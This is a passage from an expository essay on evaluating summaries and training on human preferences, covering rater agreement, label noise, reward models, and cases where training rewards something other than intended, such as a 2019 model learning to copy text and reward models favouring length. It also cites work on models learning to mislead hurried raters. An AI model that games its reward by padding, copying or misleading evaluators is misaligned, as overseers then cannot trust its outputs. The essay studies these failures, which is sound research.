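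When the researchers agree after talking, they may have discovered a standard they already shared, as when one points out that a summary has mixed up two people and the other had missed it. Or they may have created a standard by talking, as when one argues that the wedding summary should mention the bridal party and the other, who had no firm view, goes along.

To separate these explanations, two groups of researchers could discuss the same pairs without contact between the groups. If talking reveals a shared standard, the groups should mostly reach the same verdicts. If it creates one, each group could agree internally and still differ from the other. A second experiment could test whether people who have discussed one set of pairs agree more often on new pairs that they judge alone. We can't infer either result from OpenAI's single figure.

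The best available evidence on this comes from *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020), in which three experts scored 16 models' summaries of 100 news articles. They rated each summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.41. In a second round, the experts could see one another's scores and reviewed those that differed by more than two points. If two experts' scores were close, only the third expert had to review theirs. After this round, alpha was 0.71.

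Some increase in agreement was almost inevitable, because the procedure singled out the largest gaps and showed the expert who differed what the others thought. Fabbri and colleagues acknowledge the risk and say they encouraged the experts to stay critical. After the second round, the experts still disagreed most about relevance and coherence. This fits the idea that rechecking mainly corrected oversights, such as a missed false statement, and did less to change views about what matters. It isn't conclusive, since these criteria may have been the most disputed from the start.

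### Who rates, and what they can see

Fabbri and colleagues also had five crowd workers score each summary, using the same instructions as the experts. The crowd workers agreed with one another slightly more than the experts had in their first round, with an alpha of 0.49. Yet the correlation between the two groups' average scores was close to 0.

One model's summary of an article about a guard who slipped outside Buckingham Palace included the phrase "caught on camera camera camera". The experts gave it 1.7 for fluency and 5.0 for consistency, since it was badly written but true to the article. The crowd workers gave it 2.8 and 3.2. They tended to give similar scores on all four criteria, perhaps because an overall impression influenced each one. If so, adding up the separate scores would not show how they weighed one criterion against another, because they had already done that before scoring.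 The 2026 instructions to AI judges in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* address this by telling them, for example, not to lower a terse summary's conciseness score because its grammar is rough.

The experts were clearly right about the repeated word, but it is less clear that they were the right people to judge relevance. All three had written about summarisation, two in conference papers and one in a thesis. Dai, Karimi and Fang (2024) point out in *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* that "expert" in this field usually means someone with experience in summarisation or language processing. They argue that the people who write and read summaries should be more involved. Clinicians and patients, for instance, need different definitions of a comprehensible summary of a medical consultation.

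Ratings also depend on what raters can see. Liu, Fabbri and colleagues, who built the RoSE collection, had the same pool of crowd workers score summaries of 100 news articles on a scale of 1 to 5 under three conditions: with the summary alone, with the article, or with a human-written reference summary. For comparison, the researchers counted how many of the reference's individual facts each summary contained.

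| System | Summary alone | With the article | With a reference | Share of the reference's facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.72 | 3.76 | 2.74 | 0.268 |
| BART | 3.58 | 3.52 | 2.93 | 0.367 |
| BRIO | 3.51 | 3.49 | 3.07 | 0.429 |
| T0 | 3.33 | 3.24 | 2.84 | 0.295 |

GPT-3 ranked first of the four systems when raters judged summaries against the article, and last when they judged them against a reference summary. The reference summaries scored 2.94 when judged against the article, lower than all four systems. In a larger comparison of twelve systems trained on news, average scores under the two conditions had a correlation of −0.25, so systems that did well in one tended to do slightly worse in the other.

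Scores given with the article were almost the same as scores given without it, with a correlation of 0.93 across the twelve systems. Liu, Fabbri and colleagues suspect that raters were reporting a general preference that had little to do with the article. Among four raters who had each judged at least 20 or so examples, a rater's scores with the article correlated at 0.40 on average with that rater's own scores without it, but at only 0.19 with other raters' scores with it.

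A more charitable explanation is that the twelve systems may have been about equally faithful and covered similar points, so that they differed mainly in length and fluency, which raters can see without reading the article. Systems that wrote longer summaries did score higher, with a correlation of 0.88 between a system's average length and its score when raters had the article. Some readers would say the raters were rewarding coverage, and others that they were failing to penalise padding.

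How well raters agree also depends on whether they score summaries or rank them. Steen and Markert (2021), in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, had 60 people score summaries from 1 to 7 on each of two qualities, coherence and repetition. Different sets of raters instead ranked five summaries of the same article. Ranking gave better agreement than scoring on coherence (an alpha of 0.43 against 0.22) but worse agreement on repetition (0.18 against 0.27). Most summaries had no repetition, and the ranking task did not allow ties, so raters had to order equally good summaries.

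### Reliability and validity

A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Raters who always chose the longer summary would agree almost perfectly, so their choices would be highly reliable but a poor measure of quality.

In RoSE, agreement was 0.35 among raters who saw only the summary, 0.27 among those who also saw a reference summary, and 0.22 among those who also saw the article. Someone choosing a method by its agreement rate would therefore choose the first, even though raters who haven't seen the article can't know whether a summary leaves out the article's main point.

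Reliability also depends on whether the aim is to judge single summaries or whole systems. Steen and Markert split their data into halves that shared neither raters nor articles, and compared the systems' average scores in each. The correlations were between 0.91 and 0.98, even though raters agreed little on individual summaries. Averaging removes much of the variation between raters and articles, but not a preference that most raters share. Two methods could therefore each rank systems consistently and still contradict each other, as the article and reference conditions did in RoSE.

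Low reliability limits validity. Even the best possible answer key matches only the raters who prefer the more popular summary in each pair. If two raters agree 72% of the time, this majority is about 83% of raters when the split is the same for every pair, and a smaller share on average when the split varies. High reliability does not guarantee validity, because raters can agree completely and all be wrong.

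Whether OpenAI's 77% agreement rate measures validity depends on the target. If a good summary is one the researchers judge to be good by their own definition, a rater who agrees with them is choosing correctly, and the rate measures validity. If a good summary is instead one that would help a stranger give the anxious bride good advice, agreement shows only that the raters and researchers have similar tastes. Testing validity would then require finding out which summary leads to better advice.

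### The same wording for AI judges

Researchers now often use a language model in place of the human rater, and some still use the definitions from 2020. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2026) trains models on the judgements of an AI judge. The judge's prompt repeats OpenAI's descriptions of coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality almost word for word, so a language model may also count other qualities "you feel are important" towards overall quality.

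The prompt omits the rule that any unsupported statement caps the accuracy score at 5, and the warning that there are no firm rules for trading one dimension against another. The judge also gets no equivalent of the practice and feedback that taught OpenAI's raters to make those trade-offs, so it has to rely on whatever balance it learned in training.

He et al. checked ten models against existing human preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. The models agreed with the human choice 61% to 79% of the time when they scored each summary separately, and 58% to 73% when they compared the two directly. Llama 3 70B's agreement was 74% when scoring but only 58% when comparing. If the human labels are as noisy as OpenAI's training data, the ceiling on agreement is 83%, close to the best result of 79%. The best judge would then be predicting the raters' choices about as well as possible, regardless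 of what the raters were measuring.

Other prompts from 2026 handle the trade-off in different ways. *VoirDire* (2026) instructs the judge of Reddit summaries to prioritise faithfulness and coverage of the core facts, which gives an order of importance but no weights. *LLM-ReSum* (2026) has the judge score clarity, accuracy and coverage, and then overall quality separately. Brevity is not among those three criteria, nor among the ones He and colleagues define. With either prompt, the choice between A and B would depend on whether the model penalises B at all for filling a page.

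## Why training on an undefined target still improves summaries

The raters in the 2020 study often disagreed, but training on their choices still produced summaries that they clearly preferred. Stiennon and colleagues had raters compare each model's summaries with the original TL;DRs. The feedback-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters won 61% of these comparisons, while an imitation model ten times its size won 43%. A feedback-trained model with 6.7 billion parameters did even better. Raters gave 45% of its summaries a perfect 7 for overall quality, compared with 20% for the imitation model of the same size and 23% for the TL;DRs.

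These models are long out of date, but developers still train on preferences that nobody can fully define. An argument with five premises explains why this can work:

1. People can compare two summaries without being able to define a good one.
2. Some pairs have the same winner under every admissible weighting, which means every trade-off between the criteria that a reasonable reader could hold.
3. A model that has only learned to imitate leaves many such improvements to be made.
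4. Raters' random errors cancel out over many comparisons.
5. Training changes the model little enough that most of the changes are ones reasonable readers agree on.

If all five are true, training on comparisons improves summaries for every reasonable reader until the only changes left are ones those readers disagree about.

### Comparing without defining

Raters can choose the better of two summaries without a definition of a good summary, just as someone can tell which of two suitcases is heavier without knowing what a kilogram is. This works as long as their choices depend on something about the summaries. If the choices were arbitrary, a reward model couldn't learn to predict them. But the larger reward model agreed with a rater on 69.7% of pairs of summaries from the imitation model of the same size, about as often as a second rater did (70.8%, plus or minus 2.6 points).

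To find out what the reward models had learned, the researchers tested them on altered summaries. One test swapped people's roles, which would turn "I forgot to give my boss my schedule" into "My boss forgot to give me her schedule". The larger reward model preferred the original 97.2% of the time and the smaller one 92.9%. In another test, raters improved summaries with the smallest edits they could. The larger reward model preferred the edited version 82.8% of the time. A separate group of raters, who didn't know which version was edited, preferred it 84.1% of the time.

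One of these edits changed "I don't like her" to "I still like her" in a summary about a crush, and the score rose by 0.64. Another summary was about a friend who smashed the writer's phone after seeing a picture of a tarantula. It ended with the writer losing a good friend, and the edit changed "friend" to "phone". That edit improved the summary, but the score fell by 0.64.

The larger reward model was also biased towards longer summaries. When an edit improved a summary by shortening it, raters preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model preferred it only 62.6% of the time. A model trained only on which summaries raters chose can therefore learn to favour length as well as accuracy.

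### Improvements that every weighting favours

Summary A of the migraine trial beats C under every weighting because it is at least as good on every criterion. Swapping people's roles in an accurate summary creates a similar pair. Both versions are about equally long and mention the same people and events, but the swapped one is false, and no reasonable reader would prefer it.

How often one summary wins on everything depends on the criteria. Suppose there are $k$ of them and they are unrelated, so that a summary's rank on one tells us nothing about its rank on the others. Then the chance that one of two summaries wins on all of them is

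$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^k = 2^{1-k}$$

If the criteria are independent and there are no ties, one summary is better than the other on every criterion in half of all pairs with two criteria, a quarter with three, and about 3% with the six dimensions in OpenAI's instructions. The share is higher if summaries that do well on one criterion tend to do well on the others, and lower if the criteria conflict.

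Some criteria for Reddit summaries seem to be nearly unrelated. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) scored an imitation model's outputs with pairs of reward models representing different objectives. On Reddit posts, the two reward models ordered summaries the same way close to 50% of the time, the rate expected by chance. On chatbot dialogue they systematically disagreed, so improving one objective usually made the other worse.

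The same work then trained models under different weightings of two objectives for Reddit summaries, one of which was faithfulness. One training method produced nearly identical summaries under every weighting. Another, which trains a separate model for each weighting, produced only slightly different ones. The weights would make little difference if a model could improve on both objectives at once, but the summaries would also be similar if training had barely changed the model.

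*Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality* (2025) counted conflicts between criteria in two datasets of chatbot replies. In more than 10% of HelpSteer pairs, one reply was better on some criteria and worse on others, and the share rose as the number of criteria went from three to five. In BeaverTails, whose two criteria are helpfulness and harmlessness, the share was over 50%. The paper proposes generating a third reply that beats both members of a conflicting pair on every criterion. This is sometimes possible for summaries too. "The drug cut attacks by a quarter, but one in ten people had dizzy spells" is about as short as summary A and covers more, so a patient and an investor could both prefer it to A, even though they disagree about whether A or B is better.

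### What imitation leaves undone

In one of the posts from 2020, a woman with two jobs forgot to give one boss her hours at the other, so the boss left her off that week's schedule. The larger imitation model wrote that she had "been scheduled for the wrong week". This summary scored 7 for coherence, 5 for accuracy, 3 for coverage and 3 overall. The smaller feedback-trained model wrote that she hadn't given her boss the schedule and wanted to know how to make things right, and its summary scored 7, 7, 5 and 5. The second summary was at least as good on every criterion the researchers scored, but it was 35 words long and the first was 27, so a reader who cared enough about brevity could still prefer the first.

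A rough calculation shows that improvements that please everyone are easy to find at first but become rare as the summaries get better. If a summary ranks exactly in the middle of a model's output on three unrelated criteria, each new summary from the model has a 1 in 8 chance of beating it on all three. Among 16 new summaries, the chance that at least one does is $1-(7/8)^{16}$, or 88%. With six criteria, it is 22%. If the original summary already beats 90% of the model's output on each of three criteria, the chance is only 1.6%.

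In *Learning to Summarize from LLM-generated Feedback*, Song, Yun and colleagues (2024) measured summaries on several criteria before and after preference training. They collected summaries from 13 models, had a language model score them, and used DPO to train Llama 3 8B, a small open model, on pairs in which one summary scored well above the other. People then checked the trained models' summaries. In the table, faithfulness is the share of a summary's sentences that the source supports, completeness is the share of key facts that the summary covers, and conciseness is the share of its sentences that convey a key fact.

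| Model | Feedback used in training | Faithfulness | Completeness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None | 0.902 | 0.636 | 0.784 |
| Llama 3 8B | One overall score, weaker judge | 0.868 | 0.669 | 0.826 |
| Llama 3 8B | One overall score, stronger judge | 0.947 | 0.675 | 0.840 |
| Llama 3 8B | Checks of each sentence and key fact, stronger judge | 0.980 | 0.697 | 0.959 |
| Llama 3 70B | None | 0.953 | 0.659 | 0.792 |

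The single overall score is the closest to an ill-defined target, since the judge gave each summary one mark from 1 to 5. All three criteria improved with the stronger judge, as expected from the argument, but faithfulness fell with the weaker one. Separate checks of each sentence and key fact worked best, so defining the criteria was still worthwhile. The smaller differences are uncertain because people checked only 70 summaries from each model, and the feedback came from AI judges instead of human raters.

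On an automatic version of the same three measures, the first 13,000 pairs produced nearly three quarters of the gain that 92,000 pairs did. The three criteria all improved only when training rewarded all of them. Training for conciseness alone lowered completeness by 0.090, and training for completeness alone slightly lowered the other two.

Combining sentences from several of a model's candidate summaries can produce a better summary without further training. *Decoupling Generation and Selection for Budget-Constrained Faithful Summarization* (2026) tested this method. Twenty people compared the resulting summaries with ordinary ones for 100 news articles, without knowing which was which. They preferred the combined summary in 61 cases and the ordinary one in 26. The combined summaries also scored higher on consistency, relevance, clarity and conciseness, but slightly lower on coherence.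 The models, BART and Llama 3 8B, are old and small. Humans still outperformed newer models in the 2026 tests by Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, so those models also have room for improvement.

Imitating better examples might close the same gap. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge that in a fair test, raters would have spent as much time writing good summaries as comparing them, and that they could not afford to run one. Their results therefore show that training on comparisons worked better than imitating TL;DRs, but not that comparisons were the best use of the money.

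Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, have since partly filled that gap. They divided fixed numbers of training examples between TL;DRs to imitate and human comparisons from the 2020 dataset, and used GPT-4o as the judge. With fewer than 1,000 examples, imitation alone did best. With more, it was better to use mostly comparisons. On summarisation, 5,000 examples with a quarter for imitation did as well as 20,000 with three quarters for imitation. Counting examples this way treats a comparison and a written summary as equally expensive. The summaries to imitate were also ordinary TL;DRs, and carefully written ones could have done better.

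### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

Random mistakes alone would explain a 73% agreement rate if each judge were wrong about 16% of the time. Preference training can tolerate many more errors than that. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) trained a large reward model on human comparisons of Reddit summaries and treated its choices as correct. They then flipped a known share of those choices, trained a smaller model on the altered data, and used the large reward model to compare the smaller model's summaries with those of the imitation model it started from.

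When fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong, another 10 points of errors lowered the trained model's win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. The trained model still won more than half of its comparisons with 45% of the labels wrong, but not with 50%. At 45%, a small majority of the labels are still correct, which is enough to improve the model over tens of thousands of labeled comparisons.

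In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues found that leaving out raters who agreed less with the others didn't make their reward model more accurate. Labels that raters were less confident about were less useful than the rest, but including them was still better than dropping them.

In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that reward models for chatbot replies have a similar tolerance. They replaced some of the labels, which ran from −3 to 3, with random ones. The table shows how often the reward model then picked the better reply on a standard benchmark.

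| Labels replaced at random | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 84.3% |
| 25% | 80.4% |
| 50% | 75.7% |
| 75% | 72.2% |
| 100% | 53.2% |

Replacing 75% of the labels with random ones leaves more than 25% of them correct, because a random label often favours the better reply by chance. If a pair has a clear winner, about 57% of its labels would still favour the better reply, 32% would favour the worse one, and the rest would be neutral.

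Afsharrad and colleagues also tested what they call systematic errors by moving labels one step along the scale. Even moving every label did not lower accuracy on this benchmark. But each label was equally likely to move up or down, so these errors cancel out too. The test doesn't show what happens when all raters lean in the same direction.

Real errors often depend on what the summaries contain. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) accounts for this by letting the chance of a wrong label vary with the content of the pair during training. In the migraine trial, for example, C's fluency may distract raters from its overstatement. Suppose 60% of raters miss the overstatement and pick C over A. A majority of three raters then picks A only 35% of the time, and a majority of five picks it 32% of the time, so collecting more labels makes the result worse.

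A shared error can do harm even if most raters avoid it. If 5% of raters miss the overstatement, a Bradley-Terry reward model fitted to their choices scores A above C by $\log(95/5) \approx 2.9$. If 30% miss it, the gap shrinks to $\log(70/30) \approx 0.8$, and training discourages overstatement less. The premise about random errors is well supported, but it doesn't cover mistakes that raters tend to make together.

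### How far readers' interests coincide

The pairwise loss favours changes that raters agree on, because the more evenly they split, the less the policy gains from choosing one summary over the other. The four-to-three split over the anxious bride gives a score difference of only $\log(4/3) \approx 0.29$, but with the 2020 penalty of 0.05 per nat, that is still enough to offset the penalty on almost 6 nats of divergence. A slight majority preference can therefore influence the policy once the easier improvements are gone.

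We can estimate how much one reader gains when the model follows another reader's taste. This calculation is our own and doesn't come from any of the studies. Suppose two raters score a model's summaries of a post, and their scores are jointly normal with correlation $r$. They agree on a pair when both score the same summary higher, which happens with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad r = \sin\!\big(\pi(P - \tfrac{1}{2})\big)$$

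An agreement rate of 73% gives a correlation of $r \approx 0.66$ between the two raters' scores. If the scores are jointly normal and we keep whichever of 16 summaries the first rater scores highest, that rater's score for it will average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The second rater's average gain is $r$ times as large, or about 1.17 standard deviations.

| Agreement between raters | Correlation | Gain for the rater who chooses | Gain for the other rater |
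|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 0.66 | 1.77 | 1.17 |
| 65% | 0.45 | 1.77 | 0.80 |
| 60.4% | 0.32 | 1.77 | 0.57 |

When two raters agree 73% of the time, the second rater gets about two thirds of the benefit despite having no say in the choice, and would prefer the chosen summary to a random one about four times in five. At 65% agreement, the rate for the researchers' hardest comparisons, the second rater still gets almost half the benefit. A reward model that learns what many raters have in common does better than one that copies a single rater. If it learned that common part exactly, each rater's gain at 73% agreement would be $\sqrt{0.66} \times 1.77 \approx 1.44$.

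The last row uses how often raters agreed on pairs from the larger feedback-trained model. Agreement was higher, at 69% to 71%, on pairs from the imitation models. We would expect this drop if training had already made many of the improvements that everyone favours, so that the remaining differences between summaries were mainly ones people disagree about. But the margin of error is 5.9 points, and the trained model's summaries may just have been more alike.

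The calculation also assumes that the correlation stays the same under heavier optimisation, so the second rater's predicted gain keeps growing with the number of draws. But heavy optimisation eventually made the 2020 summaries worse. The normal model therefore explains why modest optimisation helps a reader whose taste differs from the raters', but we can't use it to work out when to stop optimising.

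*Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson, 2026) provides evidence that readers' interests can diverge even in ordinary training. The paper uses AlignScore, an automatic metric, to measure the faithfulness of models that summarise Reddit posts. The last column of the table is for the paper's own method, which doesn't use human preferences.

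| Model | Before preference training | After training on human preferences | After training on automatic faithfulness checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 84.9 | 73.1 | 94.2 |
| GPT-J | 89.6 | 81.5 | 93.8 |
| Llama 3.2 | 91.4 | 90.2 | 93.5 |

Training on human preferences lowered AlignScore in all three models. A second metric, FactCC, fell for two of them and rose for GPT-J. But in 2020, raters scored the feedback-trained models higher than the imitation models on accuracy, coherence and coverage. These findings don't strictly contradict each other, because automatic metrics make mistakes and the models and training differed. Preference training may also produce more detailed summaries, which contain more claims that could be wrong. If so, a reader who wants coverage and one who cares only about faithfulness would disagree about whether the training helped.

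Ye and colleagues score pairs of similar summaries with two weak faithfulness metrics and train only on pairs where the metrics agree, discarding the other 27% to 37%. Discarding these pairs gave a higher AlignScore than keeping them in 11 of 16 settings. But when ChatGPT judged overall quality, the resulting summaries won only 39% to 43% of comparisons with those from models trained on human preferences. ChatGPT's explanations suggested that it preferred more detailed summaries. Both metrics measure faithfulness, so their agreement doesn't mean that readers with different priorities would agree.

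### Who measures the improvement

The strongest objection to the 2020 results is that the raters who judged the trained models came from the same group whose choices were used to train them. If these raters shared a taste unrelated to quality, the models would learn it and the raters would then reward it. Several checks rule out particular tastes of this kind.

Length was the most obvious explanation, since the feedback-trained models wrote longer summaries than the TL;DRs. Stiennon and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicted raters' choices from which models wrote the two summaries and the ratio of their lengths. Setting the lengths equal lowered the larger model's win rate against the TL;DRs by about 5 points, to roughly 65%, so raters' preference for longer summaries explains only part of the result.

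Copying could also have explained the improvement, since raters had preferred the 2019 model's summaries largely because it copied sentences. But the larger feedback-trained model copied slightly less than the imitation model of the same size. About 46% of the word pairs in its summaries also appeared in the post in the same order, compared with 49% for the imitation model.

The researchers also tried the Reddit models on news articles from CNN/Daily Mail. The table gives raters' average scores for overall quality, on a scale from 1 to 7, and the average length in characters.

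| Source of the summary | Overall quality | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation model, trained on Reddit | 4.41 | 127 |
| Feedback-trained model, trained on Reddit | 5.25 | 175 |
| Imitation model, trained on news | 5.40 | 300 |
| Reference summaries | 5.54 | 314 |
| First three sentences of the article | 6.23 | 475 |

All three models had 6.7 billion parameters. The feedback-trained model scored nearly as well as the one trained on news, with summaries just over half as long, so it had learned more than what makes a good Reddit summary. But the researchers' own raters again did the scoring, and they gave the highest marks in this table to the longest text.

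The test with swapped roles depends less on taste, because the original summary is better whatever else a reader likes. It shows that the reward model could recognise one kind of error, but not that the policy made fewer of them. Song and colleagues' human checks are independent in another way, because language models provided the training feedback and people then checked individual sentences and key facts, though someone still had to decide which facts were key.

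The correlation between raters can't answer the objection, because it is the same whether they share a standard of quality or a bias. Two raters who agree 73% of the time share 66% of the variance in their scores. Keeping one rater's favourite of 16 summaries therefore raises the other's score by 1.17 standard deviations, but the effect on quality depends on the source of the shared variance. If all of it comes from quality, quality rises by $\sqrt{0.66} \times 1.77 \approx 1.44$ standard deviations. If half comes from a liking for confident wording, unrelated to quality, the gain is 1.02. If all of it comes from that liking, quality doesn't improve, and it falls if confident summaries also tend to overstate their sources.

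## When raters reward something other than what was meant

Raters may share a preference for something easier to notice than quality, such as confident wording. This preference is hard to detect because the reward model predicts their choices well and new raters from the same group approve of the result.

### A mistaken target and a weak proxy

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, separate three scores that an output can have. $R^*$ measures what the designers really want, and finding it usually takes experts with no time limit. $R^{\text{human}}$ is the verdict of ordinary raters in a hurry. $R^{\text{train}}$ is the score used in training, typically a reward model's prediction of that verdict. If all three are on the same scale, we can split the error in the training score into two parts:

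$$R^{\text{train}} - R^* = \big(R^{\text{train}} - R^{\text{human}}\big) + \big(R^{\text{human}} - R^*\big)$$

The first bracket is large when the proxy is weak, meaning the reward model predicts the raters badly. If the raters judge something other than what the designers meant, the target is mistaken and the second bracket is large.

More data or a larger reward model can improve a weak proxy. In a 2020 test, Stiennon and colleagues added "What should I do?" to summaries from a forum where people share embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice. The smaller reward model scored the version with the added question higher about two thirds of the time, and the larger one did so about a quarter of the time. But the larger model did worse when comparing a post's title with the same title written twice. It scored the single title higher in only 58% of cases, compared with 85% for the smaller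 model.

Neither remedy helps with a mistaken target. Doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1%, but accuracy here means agreement with raters. More labels can even make things worse. If most raters miss the overstatement in summary C of the migraine trial, adding more votes makes that summary more likely to win.

People can often spot a weak proxy by reading the trained model's summaries, as they did with the barely readable ones from models trained on ROUGE. Wen and colleagues consider this fault less harmful because people can reject outputs they recognise as bad. But reading the outputs doesn't expose a mistaken target if the readers have the same blind spot as the raters. The designers then need a different judge, such as an expert with more time or someone who has to act on the summary.

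### The model that copied

The clearest case for summaries is OpenAI's 2019 study, in which Ziegler and colleagues trained a model on 60,000 human labels. Raters preferred its summaries to the human-written references 96% of the time on Reddit posts and 84% on news articles. The result worried the researchers, who examined the summaries and found that the model was mostly copying, lifting whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles.

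The model copied selectively. Its summaries of Reddit posts began with the post's first three words 28% of the time, but only 0.2% of the time when the post opened with a word like "hi" or "so". The researchers don't attribute this to the reward model, since the original language model also skipped such openings.

They also checked 30 summaries per dataset from each of four models, counting a summary as accurate if the source supported all its statements. The copying model got 26 right on Reddit posts and 29 on news. The table shows how often raters preferred the copying model to each alternative, and how many of the alternative's 30 summaries were accurate.

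| Alternative | Copying model preferred, Reddit | Copying model preferred, news | Alternative accurate, Reddit | Alternative accurate, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original language model | 96% | 91% | 6 | 6 |
| Imitation model | 97% | 80% | 8 | 19 |
| Imitation model, then trained on feedback | 80% | 74% | 11 | 20 |
| Human-written reference | 96% | 84% | Not counted | Not counted |
| First three sentences of the source | 45% | 40% | Not counted | Not counted |

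Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. The original model sometimes copied, and because those summaries were accurate, training reinforced the habit. This explains the first three rows of the table. The other models paraphrased badly, often swapping names or splicing sentences together, so a rater who cared about accuracy should have preferred the model that copied.

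It doesn't explain why raters also preferred copied text to summaries that people had written. The researchers suggest that some raters were mainly checking for copying, which is much quicker than checking whether a paraphrase is true. They describe this as a mismatch between the quality they wanted the model to learn and what the raters evaluated.

The quality checks were poorly suited to catching this. Scale AI, the company that supplied the raters, tested freelancers on questions where several trusted raters had agreed and removed those who did badly, which filters out people who click at random. But if the trusted raters used the same shortcut, everyone who shared it would pass, and those who read more carefully might fail. The models also kept changing while the raters worked, so by the time the company identified a poor rater, some of their labels could already be in the training data.

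Training on 60,000 labels instead of 30,000 made no clear difference to how much raters liked the summaries. On Reddit posts, raters preferred the 30,000-label model by 60% to 40%, while on news they preferred the 60,000-label model by 62% to 38%. The researchers attributed much of this to chance variation between training runs, so we can't conclude from this comparison that the extra labels did harm.

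### Whether copying was a fault

The researchers hadn't told the raters to penalise copying. They had asked for accurate summaries that made sense on their own, and a few well-chosen sentences from the source can meet both conditions. For news, they had even told raters to mark a summary down for any quotation that wasn't word for word in the article. On this view, the model did what the raters asked, and the researchers had left part of what they wanted out of the instructions.

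The bottom row of the table is the best evidence against that defence. Raters preferred a post's first three sentences to the trained model's summary, and preferred those sentences to the reference 97% of the time. But the opening of a Reddit post can leave out its main point. The anxious bride begins by saying that she isn't sure whether she wants advice, that she got engaged in March 2013, and that the planning has been a struggle. Those sentences are faithful to the post, but they don't mention the dress or her mother.

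When Stiennon and colleagues trained their own raters in 2020, summaries that simply copied from Reddit posts did poorly. The same kind of summary had beaten the references 96% of the time in 2019, which suggests that the earlier raters were using a different standard. But the references may also have improved. The 2020 team kept only TL;DRs of 24 to 48 tokens, having found that those under 16 were usually poor, whereas the summaries that raters saw from the 2019 models were 55 to 75 tokens long. If many of the 2019 references were very short, part of that 96% reflects a reasonable dislike of them.

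On news, the trained raters still preferred copied openings. They gave the first three sentences of an article 6.23 out of 7 and the reference summary 5.54. After adjustment for its greater length, the copied text scored 5.68, still slightly ahead. The researchers read the raters' explanations where the gaps were largest and found them sensible, since so many of the reference summaries were bad. Copying therefore seems much less of a fault on news, where journalists put the main points first, than on Reddit posts, where the opening is often preamble.

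Copied text is usually accurate, so a careful judge will favour it to some extent, and a preference for it isn't always a sign of laziness. When the 2020 team compared pairs of summaries from the smaller imitation model, the raters chose the one that copied more 58% of the time. The researchers chose it 62% of the time, with a margin of error of 4 points.

### What the 2020 team changed

Stiennon and colleagues changed how they collected labels. They sent raters large batches of comparisons and retrained the models between batches, which gave the researchers time to check the raters' work. They also trained the raters closely, as described earlier. Raters and researchers agreed more often, and the larger feedback-trained model no longer copied more than the imitation model it started from.

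The better raters may not be the only reason copying dropped. In 2020 the policy started from a model that already imitated human TL;DRs, and the penalty kept it near that model. The 2019 model that copied so heavily started from a language model that hadn't been trained on human summaries. When Ziegler and colleagues gave an imitation model the same feedback training, it copied whole sentences only 6% of the time on Reddit posts and 30% on news, even with the 2019 raters. The 2020 models were also larger, and so probably better at paraphrasing without mistakes. Isolating the effect of the raters would require training the same starting model on both sets of labels.

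### Length

Length bias comes partly from the raters and partly from the reward model. In the 2020 test with edited summaries, the larger reward model undervalued improvements that made a summary shorter. A more detailed breakdown by the same researchers also covers edits that added text, though its figures differ slightly from those given earlier.

| Effect of the improving edit | People prefer the edit | Larger reward model prefers the edit |
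|---|---|---|
| Makes the summary shorter | 76.2% | 66.0% |
| Makes the summary longer | 88.6% | 89.2% |
| Difference | 12.4 points | 23.2 points |

People were more likely to accept an improvement that added text than one that removed it. This could be a bias, or adding a missing fact may usually help more than cutting a spare phrase. The difference was nearly twice as large for the reward model. The excess comes from the model being a weak proxy for the raters, who didn't favor added text as strongly.

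The pattern is similar in ordinary pairs from the larger imitation model, where raters chose the longer summary 57% of the time and the reward model chose it 60% of the time. This preference matters more in training than its size suggests. It is about as large as the four-to-three split over the anxious bride, which was enough to offset the penalty on almost 6 nats of divergence, and the policy can increase its reward on every post by writing a longer summary.

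The Reddit task limited the damage by capping summaries at 48 tokens, but chatbots usually have no such cap. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), training an 8-billion-parameter model against a reward model doubled the average length of its answers on one benchmark, from 1,171 tokens to 2,343. Most of the added length was unnecessary for the improvement. When the researchers rescaled the reward to discourage padding, the benchmark score still rose from 77.2 to 92.8, with answers averaging 1,178 tokens.

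Removing the bias from the reward model has proved harder. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) found a correlation of 0.53 between length and score in a standard Bradley-Terry reward model, even though its training data contained no explicit preference for length. The paper's correction did better than the other methods it tested, but lowered the correlation only to 0.47. *One Bias After Another* (2026) still measured a correlation of 0.27 in Skywork-Llama-8B, one of a family of reward models trained to have no length bias. In another reward model, a correction meant to reduce the correlation raised it from 0.37 to 0.44 on unfamiliar data.

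These correlations don't measure bias alone, because a longer answer is sometimes better. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) examines two earlier methods that ignored this when weakening the link between length and reward. Both made the reward model worse at predicting people's choices and more than doubled its failures on prompts where people wanted the longer answer. The paper also argues that suppressing one bias pushes the policy towards others. For example, a model that can no longer raise its reward by writing more about the migraine drug might do so by sounding more certain about it. All four studies concern general reward models and chatbot answers, so they don't show how large the effect would be for summaries with a fixed length limit.

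### Confident wording

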